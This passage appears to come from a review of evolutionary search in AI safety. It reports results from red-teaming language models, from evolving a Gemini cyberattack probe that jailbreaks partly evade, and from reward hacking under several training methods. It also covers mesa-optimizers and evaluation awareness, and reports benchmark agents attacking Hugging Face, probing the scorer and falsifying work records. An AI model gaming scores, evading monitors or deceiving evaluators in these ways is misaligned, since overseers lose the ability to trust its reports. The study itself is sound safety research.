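After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages describe prompts the search had selected, so they don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. The method did worse when it ignored the prompts already in the grid or when it mutated each prompt only within its own cell, which supports Mouret and Clune's point about searching all the cells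 together.

On average, a prompt evolved against one model was half as successful against another, but the success rate depended on which model it was evolved against. Prompts evolved against Llama 2 worked on Mistral 64% of the time, while those evolved against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. A tester who searches for faults in a weak model may therefore learn little about a stronger one.

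Small variations of one prompt can fill many cells, so a full grid may still have little variety. Samvelyan and colleagues discarded any new prompt whose wording was too close to its parent's. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99% but made the prompts far more alike.

Later methods mostly try to make the attacks more varied. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) reports significantly better coverage of its grid than every competing method on every model tested, and a better combined score for quality and variety. The advantage remained when a different language model judged the style of each prompt. *T-MAP* (2026) tests agents that use tools, so a failure can be a series of harmful actions. It had a higher success rate than the other methods tested and the broadest coverage of the 64 cells in its grid, but the paper warns that coverage is not a definitive measure of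 diversity. The paper therefore also counts the distinct sequences of tools the agents used, and T-MAP produced the most. One competing method had filled much of its grid with attacks that only partly succeeded. The 2026 study of speciation drops the grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text, so the categories don't have to be chosen in advance.

### Retraining on the failures

Developers can use a collection of failures to train the system not to repeat them. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 of the evolved prompts and tested it on 300 others. The success rate of those 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge dropped only slightly. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded.

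The second figure better indicates what an attacker could do. The 300 held-out prompts came from searches against the old model, so they tended to use the weaknesses that the training had just covered, whereas a fresh search could look for others. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) found the same pattern in models that match pictures with text, where retraining stopped the existing fooling images but not newly evolved ones.

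In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) tested a model that marks mathematical reasoning step by step. Their search took correct solutions and looked for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the overall mark. It found 44 such edits when the overall mark was the average of the step marks, and one when it was the lowest step mark. Padding a solution with high-scoring steps raises the average but doesn't raise the lowest mark.

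The table shows what fresh searches found in these and earlier experiments, before and after retraining.

| Study | System and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Digit network, patterned images: confidence | 99.99% | Many still at 99.99% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | AlexNet, patterned images: median confidence | 88.1% | 11.7% |
| Gupta and colleagues | AlexNet, patterned images: median confidence | 90.8% | 84.0% |
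| Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50, static: median confidence | 79.5% | 2.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50, a few changed pixels: median confidence | 98.0% | 99.7%, with three times the attempts |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Llama 2-chat 7B: prompts that succeeded | 92% | 39% |
| Shihab and Afrin | Reward model: exploit rate | 14.8% | 3.7–7.4% |

Retraining helped in several cases but hardly at all in others. The two AlexNet results disagree sharply, perhaps because the teams retrained differently. Nguyen and colleagues gave the new "fooling images" class about seven times as many pictures as any other class, and report that retraining did not prevent fooling without this imbalance. Their retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognisable pictures as fooling images. People had bred these pictures on a website that used the same kind of genome. The network had learned to detect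 a style of picture, which would be little protection against a search that used another style.

Shihab and Afrin attribute their improvements to training on adversarial examples in general, not to the diversity of the archive, so the case for collecting varied failures is stronger for finding faults than for fixing them.

### Evolving a monitor for Gemini

Evolutionary search can also design safeguards. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used *probes* to try to detect when users ask Google DeepMind's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. They need very little extra computation because the model has already done most of the calculation.

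Training on long prompts took 22 times as many resources as training on short ones, so the team used short ones. A standard design called an attention probe then missed 88% of attacks in long prompts. This kind of probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, which can dilute a short harmful passage. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 and 100,000 harmless ones score 0, the plain average is about 0.005, while the maximum is 10.

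Kramár and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the attention probe as its initial program. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half of the gap in test error between that probe and the best they thought possible. The final design's weighted error on test data was 2.53%, down from 3.53%, and it missed 5% of the attacks in long prompts. It used the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, a version of an idea the researchers also developed. The probe the researchers selected for further work had a weighted error of 2.64%, which was not significantly different statistically from the final design's.

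The search score did not include *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. On a set of known jailbreaks, the original probe missed 2.4% of attacks, an earlier evolved design missed 42.3%, and the final evolved design missed 11.3%. The final design also raised fewer false alarms on short prompts, so part of the increase in missed attacks may be a tradeoff for fewer false alarms.

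Gains on the search score were larger than gains on the test data. Kramár and colleagues blame noise. A probe's performance depends partly on the random numbers that start its training, and a search that keeps the best of 2,500 results also keeps lucky starts. They believe that a large early improvement in the run was mostly luck of this kind. Their remedy was to train each design several times and combine the results. If a single result has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent ones has a standard deviation of

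$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

so halving the noise takes four times as much training. The test data also came from different sources than the data behind the search score, which would tend to shrink the gains further.

The reward hacking happened in a separate run, in which AlphaEvolve was improving the prompts used to test the probes. Some candidates produced test prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted a missing answer as a successful attack, so these candidates scored well. The team changed the evaluator to count missing answers as failures. They recommend starting with short runs and tracking measures that the search does not optimise.

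### False alarms and empty cells

The crashed servers show how much this kind of testing depends on the judge. Samvelyan and colleagues also evolved prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks, and an automatic judge classed every prompt in the final grids as a success. Human experts agreed with the judge 92% to 94% of the time for the two smaller models and 80% of the time for the two larger ones. Human judgement is an imperfect standard too, since two raters agreed with each other only 83% of the time on general safety.

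Even a fairly accurate judge can make a safe model look unsafe, because the search keeps its mistakes. Suppose a model never fails, the judge wrongly flags 5% of its answers, and the search spreads 2,000 candidates evenly over 100 cells. Each cell gets 20 candidates, and the chance that at least one of them is a false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

The grid would show failures in about 64 cells. The tester can remove this error by checking the finds by hand, since 100 prompts are few enough to read. The opposite mistake is harder to correct, because if the judge never recognises some kind of failure, the search does not select for examples of it and the tester has none to check.

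An empty cell is also ambiguous because, as Mouret and Clune point out, either no candidate with those features exists or the search has missed it. The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows filled a cell that its designers had thought impossible to fill.

Filling and repairing most of the cells also does not limit how severe the worst remaining failure can be. Shihab and Afrin showed this on an artificial grid of 576 cells where they knew the severity of every failure. They set the severity of each cell the search had reached to a low level, then measured the worst failure remaining. As coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the worst remaining failure stayed at 95% of the original maximum severity. At 96% coverage, it was still 62%.

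They prove that a guarantee needs more than a count of cells. Suppose every possible attack lies within a distance $r$ of one the tester has checked, the checked attacks have a severity of at most $\varepsilon$, and severity changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then no attack can be worse than

$$\varepsilon+Lr$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$, $L=0.5$ and $r=0.2$, the limit is 0.12. But for prompts in ordinary language, nobody has an agreed way to measure the distance or agreed values for $L$ and $r$.

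Random testing is a relatively easy way to bound how often a system fails in real use, though it can't rule out failures entirely. If 3,000 requests drawn at random from real use produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, because $0.999^{3000}\approx 0.05$. An evolutionary search that finds nothing in 3,000 attempts doesn't justify such a bound, because its candidates are not a random sample. But evolutionary search is much better at finding rare failures that an attacker would look for, so a tester needs both methods.

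## How far the lessons apply to AI trained by other methods

Developers usually train the weights of a large language model by *gradient descent* rather than evolution. This method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect a measure of success, then adjusts all the weights at once. The model first learns to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The falling towers and deleted answer files would be a poor guide to such models if they came from something peculiar to mutation and selection. But if faulty scores caused them, the same trouble should appear whenever a search is strong enough to find the fault.

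### What evolution and reinforcement learning do with a score

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, has the model answer one question several times and scores each answer. If answer $i$ scores $r_i$, and the group has mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the answer's *advantage* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0. The correct answers have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones have an advantage of about −0.58. GRPO then uses backpropagation to find the weight changes that make every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers score the same, the model learns nothing from this question, much as selection stopped working once every program in the repair experiment had a perfect score.

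An evolution strategy scores perhaps 30 noisy copies of the whole model. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares this method directly with GRPO. Backpropagation gives GRPO more information about the candidate, because it traces an answer back to the weights that produced it. But neither method gets any information about why an answer scored well. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of a high-scoring answer, including any that fooled the checker.

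The best case for treating reward hacking as a general problem of optimisation is that it appears under different training methods. Bäuerle and colleagues call it common in both reinforcement learning and evolutionary systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts DeepMind's safety gridworlds to language models, concludes that it is "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models". In those experiments, the models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one.

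The best reply is that an imperfect score need not lead to hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest example, a score that always equals the true quality plus a constant. This score is wrong about every answer but ranks them all correctly, so optimisation can't exploit it. An error does harm only if it changes the ranking and the search can reach the answers it affects.

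It is tempting to conclude that gentler methods are safer because they keep a model close to where it started. A standard measure of how far a model's outputs have shifted is the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the model gives every answer with the same probability as before. Picking the best of $n$ answers can shift the outputs by at most

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. Yet a batch of that size will probably include a one-in-1,000 exploit, as in the earlier example with the rare error, and if the exploit scores highest it wins. Wahi therefore argues that distance alone can't rank the methods by how vulnerable they are. He also describes a production system in which no weights changed at all. A revised prompt adopted the vocabulary that an automatic judge preferred, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision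 at identifying defects stayed the same.

### A claim that evolution strategies cheat less

Qiu, Gan and colleagues have argued that evolution is the safer method. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), they used an evolution strategy to adjust all the weights of language models with up to eight billion parameters. Two of them, Risto Miikkulainen and Babak Hodjat, also contributed anecdotes to Lehman's collection.

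To test for reward hacking, they trained the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give shorter answers. Each question came with the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color". If $y$ is the model's answer and $s$ is the shortest correct one, the reward was

$$R=-\bigl|\operatorname{len}(y)-\operatorname{len}(s)\bigr|$$

where $\operatorname{len}$ counts characters. The score takes no account of whether the answer is right, or even a word. GRPO sometimes trained models that replied with a few nonsensical symbols. Developers usually guard against this with a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from its original behaviour. Qiu and colleagues tried several sizes of penalty, with four runs of each, and gave the evolution strategy no penalty.

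| Method | KL penalty | Mean reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| Evolution strategy, less noise | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| Evolution strategy, more noise | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

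The rewards are evidently on a different scale from the formula, which never gives a positive number. The averages leave out the models that hacked, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO runs that did not.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO picks each token partly at random, so it has many chances to find a symbol that raises the reward. In their evolution strategy, each noisy model writes its most likely answer, so a trick appears only if a change to the weights makes it the most likely answer. The second is that an evolution strategy rewards the average performance of a group of similar models, and a hack that depends on precise weights scores badly on average.

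The second explanation is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a hack adds $H$ to the score at one exact setting of the weights, and the gain falls off as a bell curve of width $w$ in each of $d$ directions. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ around that setting reduces the average gain to

$$H\left(\frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

With $H=20$, $d=10$ and $w=\sigma$, the average gain is only 0.6. If the hack tolerates changes ten times as large, the average gain rises to 19. So the noise protects against fragile hacks but offers almost no protection against sturdy ones. An evolution strategy found the previously unknown bug in Q\*bert.

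Another weakness of the conciseness test is that a three-character string of nonsense scores exactly as well as "Red". The experiment therefore compared which of two equally high-scoring solutions each method tended to reach. It did not test whether an evolution strategy would avoid a loophole that scores higher than the intended solution, as loopholes did in most of the cases from Sims onwards.

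### What later comparisons found

In a later paper, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same implementation of the evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% for the evolution strategy and at most 14.8% for GRPO with a small Qwen model. With the same model, Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% for the evolution strategy and 56.4% for GRPO, and GRPO was ahead in seven of their eight comparisons. They suggest that the two studies differed in their implementations, settings or evaluations. If GRPO was badly set up in the earlier puzzle experiments, it may have been badly set up in the conciseness test too.

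The evolution strategy also damaged abilities the model already had. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by about 10% from its best value and kept falling after the Countdown score had levelled off. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a four-billion-weight model on four tasks in a row, with either an evolution strategy or GRPO. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions rose with the evolution strategy and fell with GRPO. The low KL divergence that Qiu's team had reported appeared on the first task but not afterwards. Training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 under the evolution strategy and by 0.01 under GRPO.

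Hoy and colleagues explain the drift as a random walk. Most directions in a space of billions of weights have no effect on the task, so nothing in the score opposes movement along them. With step size $\alpha$, $d$ weights, $T$ updates and $N$ noisy copies, the length of such a walk should be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}}$$

With the settings for the first task ($\alpha=0.00075$, $d\approx 4$ billion, $T=100$ and $N=30$), the expected change from noise alone is 86.6. The measured change was 87.28, so by this calculation nearly all of it was noise and only a tiny part was learning.

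Such drift might also erode a model's refusals, but these experiments measured only general abilities. Ba and colleagues argue that large drift need not cause forgetting. In their experiments, a small subset of larger weight changes produced the gains, the rest had little effect, and older abilities mostly survived under suitable settings. They blame the earlier losses on overfitting to small training sets.

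These comparisons concern accuracy, variety and forgetting, not reward hacking. The claim that evolution strategies lead to less reward hacking still appears to rest on one model, one task and four runs per setting.

### Evolution and reinforcement learning on the same loopholes

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. The team built 72 simulated environments in which a language model proposes strategies under a set of regulations and scores points for the outcome. Thirty-two were based on real rules that authorities later amended to close loopholes. Liu's team removed the amendments and checked how many of the loopholes a search would find again. Another 20 environments had invented loopholes, and the last 20 moved those same loopholes into fictional worlds.

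In one environment, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on an air fare and 50 points for arriving. Reinforcement learning produced a plan that included booking a cheaper flight to a more distant city and getting off at the connection. The plan matched nine of the ten airline rules that Liu's team had removed.

The evolutionary method kept a population of strategies and had the language model mutate and combine them, without changing the model's weights. A third method simply sampled strategies from the model. Each method had the same number of attempts. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes each method found.

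| Method | Real regulations | Invented loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Independent sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |

On the real regulations, reinforcement learning found the most loopholes, and 91% of its strategies matched a known one, compared with 79% for evolution. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weight updates, which let the search continue after each discovery. But the real loopholes were public, so the model's training data may have described them. In the fictional worlds, where such knowledge would have helped less, plain sampling did best. The evolved strategies included more severe exploits, according to an automatic judge, but they were vaguer and less feasible.

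Whether the airline plan is reward hacking depends on whose goal counts, because the plan gives the traveller exactly what the score rewards but defeats the purpose of the airline's pricing rules. Either way, three quite different search methods each found around half of the loopholes, which supports the view that the method matters less than the gaps in the rules. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first successful loophole but left the number found largely unchanged.

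Models can also pursue a score when their weights are not being updated. In July 2026, some 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Many of those that first looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible because of an oversight. The incident shows that a focus on the evaluator can persist after training and cause damage outside the test, but the report doesn't trace the behaviour to a particular stage of training, so the incident can't show which kind of optimisation produced it.

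### Human evolution and unintended goals

In reward hacking, the system's behaviour still earns a high score. A creature that falls over, for example, is doing what the fitness function rewards. A more worrying claim is that training can produce a system with its own goals, which happen to earn a good score during training but lead to different behaviour afterwards.

The standard terms for this claim come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). The *base optimizer* is the training process, such as gradient descent. It may produce a *mesa-optimizer*, which the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) defines as a learned model that itself searches through possible plans or outputs for those that best meet some objective. The mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the training objective, and *inner alignment* is the problem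 of making the two agree.

Humans are the usual example, as they were for Ecoffet and colleagues. Selection for reproduction gave people hunger and sexual desire, but people now use birth control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that knowing what a process selects for isn't enough to predict what its products will want. Someone who knew only that evolution favoured people who found energy-rich food would hardly have predicted a market for calorie-free sweeteners.

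Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the analogy between genetic evolution and AI training. He argues specifically against the prediction, made by some people, that an AI's abilities will jump once training has built a faster learner inside it, much as human abilities grew explosively in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

Pope objects that evolution works on two levels. An animal learns throughout its life, in billions of small steps, but nearly all of that learning dies with it. Selection only slightly changes the mix of genes in the next generation. Human abilities grew rapidly once people began to pass on what they had learned, because this preserved an enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost. Each step of gradient descent already starts from the weights that the previous step left, so learning isn't lost in this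 way and there is no comparable gain to be had from preserving it.

The same distinction weakens the argument about goals. A human genome has about three billion letters, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so genes can't set most of those connections individually. They set up a body, some drives and a way of learning, and experience then shapes the connections. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour. On this view, training corresponds to one person's upbringing, while evolution corresponds to a developer's choice of architecture and training data.

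Critics have answered that other animals also pass on some learned behaviour, so the contrast between humans and earlier animals is less sharp. They add that a good explanation of one jump in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant to every other question about AI.

Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet almost everyone agrees that people want other things too. They disagree about whether this gap came from selection in general or from selection shaping behaviour only indirectly, through genes. Training behaviour directly narrows the gap, but only in situations that the training covers. Suppose two goals lead to the same action in 99.9% of situations. With 1,000 random training examples, there is a 37% chance that none of them distinguishes the two goals. With 10,000, the chance is below 0.01%. But if the goals lead to different actions only in situations that never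 occur in training, adding more examples won't reveal the difference. Contraception was such a situation for our ancestors.

It is also uncertain whether today's models contain mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues called their work "still only speculative" and said that inner alignment would not be a concern if mesa-optimizers turned out to be very unlikely. Experiments in evolutionary computation do little to settle this, because most of the evolved controllers had no goals that anyone could separate from their behaviour. The closest cases are simulated animals like those of Ellefsen and colleagues, whose networks could learn during their lives, but even they failed simply by alternating between eating and refusing food.

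### Competition among deployed systems

Dan Hendrycks applies evolution differently in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that selection will act on AI systems after their release, whatever method trained them. In his view, competition will lead companies and armed forces to adopt the systems that serve them best and give them more and more autonomy. He expects systems that deceive people and gather power to spread at the expense of the rest.

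Evolution requires copying, inherited variation and unequal success. AI systems meet the copying condition most easily, because a model is a file. But selection can't act on identical copies, so the variation has to come from different models, or from the prompts, memories and tools around them. A prompt can serve well as a genome. Wahi points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, but that people can also read the prompt, compare versions and go back to an earlier one.

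Inheritance between generations of models is harder to judge. A developer who trains a new model from scratch passes on data and methods instead of weights, so a quirk of the old model may vanish. The quirk is more likely to survive if the new model learns from the old one's outputs, or if an agent edits its own code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Running agents can also pass on behaviour without any training. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board that OpenAI's agents set up, and that most of the messages came to be about ways to cheat. New arrivals picked up the methods and working habits of the agents already there. This spread took days and resembled cultural transmission more than genetic inheritance.

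The weakest step in the argument is the claim that harmful traits will spread. Under the Price equation, selection makes a trait more common only if the trait is correlated with leaving more copies, and developers and their customers decide which commercial models are copied. This is closer to breeding than to natural selection, so people can select against a trait they can see. Harmful traits could still spread, however, because customers may prefer a system that flatters them or hides its mistakes.

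Suppose a harmful variant starts with 1% of all copies and multiplies 10% faster than its rivals in each period. It reaches half of the total after about 48 periods. If people find and remove a tenth of the harmful copies in every period, the variant's relative growth factor falls to $1.1\times0.9=0.99$, and it slowly dies out. The removal doesn't have to be thorough, but it must stay equally effective when the variant changes. If one version is harder to detect, its growth factor moves back towards 1.1 and it replaces the other versions.

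So the argument applies less to the present market than to a possible future in which people no longer choose which systems survive. That could happen if agents could pay for their own computing and copy themselves, or if companies felt unable to withdraw a profitable system.

### Recognising a test

Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the input numbers used in his test. Researchers worry that language models could similarly behave differently when tested, and they call a model's ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*.

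In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to judge which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while a group of people scored 0.92.

If the model's judgements follow a normal distribution, 0.83 corresponds to being right about three times in four on both kinds of transcript. Suppose such a model misbehaved only when it judged a situation to be real. It would mistake a quarter of tests for real use, so the chance that it misbehaved in at least one of 20 independent tests would be

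$$1-0.75^{20}\approx 99.7\%$$

The protection is weaker in practice, because similar tests share the same signs that they are tests, and a model could hold back from misbehaving unless it was nearly certain it wasn't being tested. Newer models may also be better at distinguishing tests from real use.

Systems that recognise a test can respond to it in different ways. Ofria's organisms, which couldn't reason about the test, held back, but OpenAI's agents behaved worse because they knew they were taking a benchmark. The agents discussed what the scorer would check, and many wrongly believed that it would read the records of their work for signs of cheating. According to METR, some looked for ways to falsify those records, and about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

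Both kinds of behaviour need a cue that reveals the test and some advantage in responding to it. In Ofria's experiment, the advantage came from a penalty inside the test and a reward outside it. Ordinary training of a language model penalises bad behaviour in situations that the developers score, but does not reward it elsewhere.

The other half appears if developers train on feedback from real use. A model that flatters customers or bends a rule to please them might then earn rewards in deployment that it would lose in a safety test, and training would favour a model that could tell the two apart. Liu and colleagues warn of a related risk, that such feedback could reinforce a model's use of loopholes in society's rules. They recommend that developers audit outcomes before using them for training, which would also remove much of the incentive to behave differently in a test.
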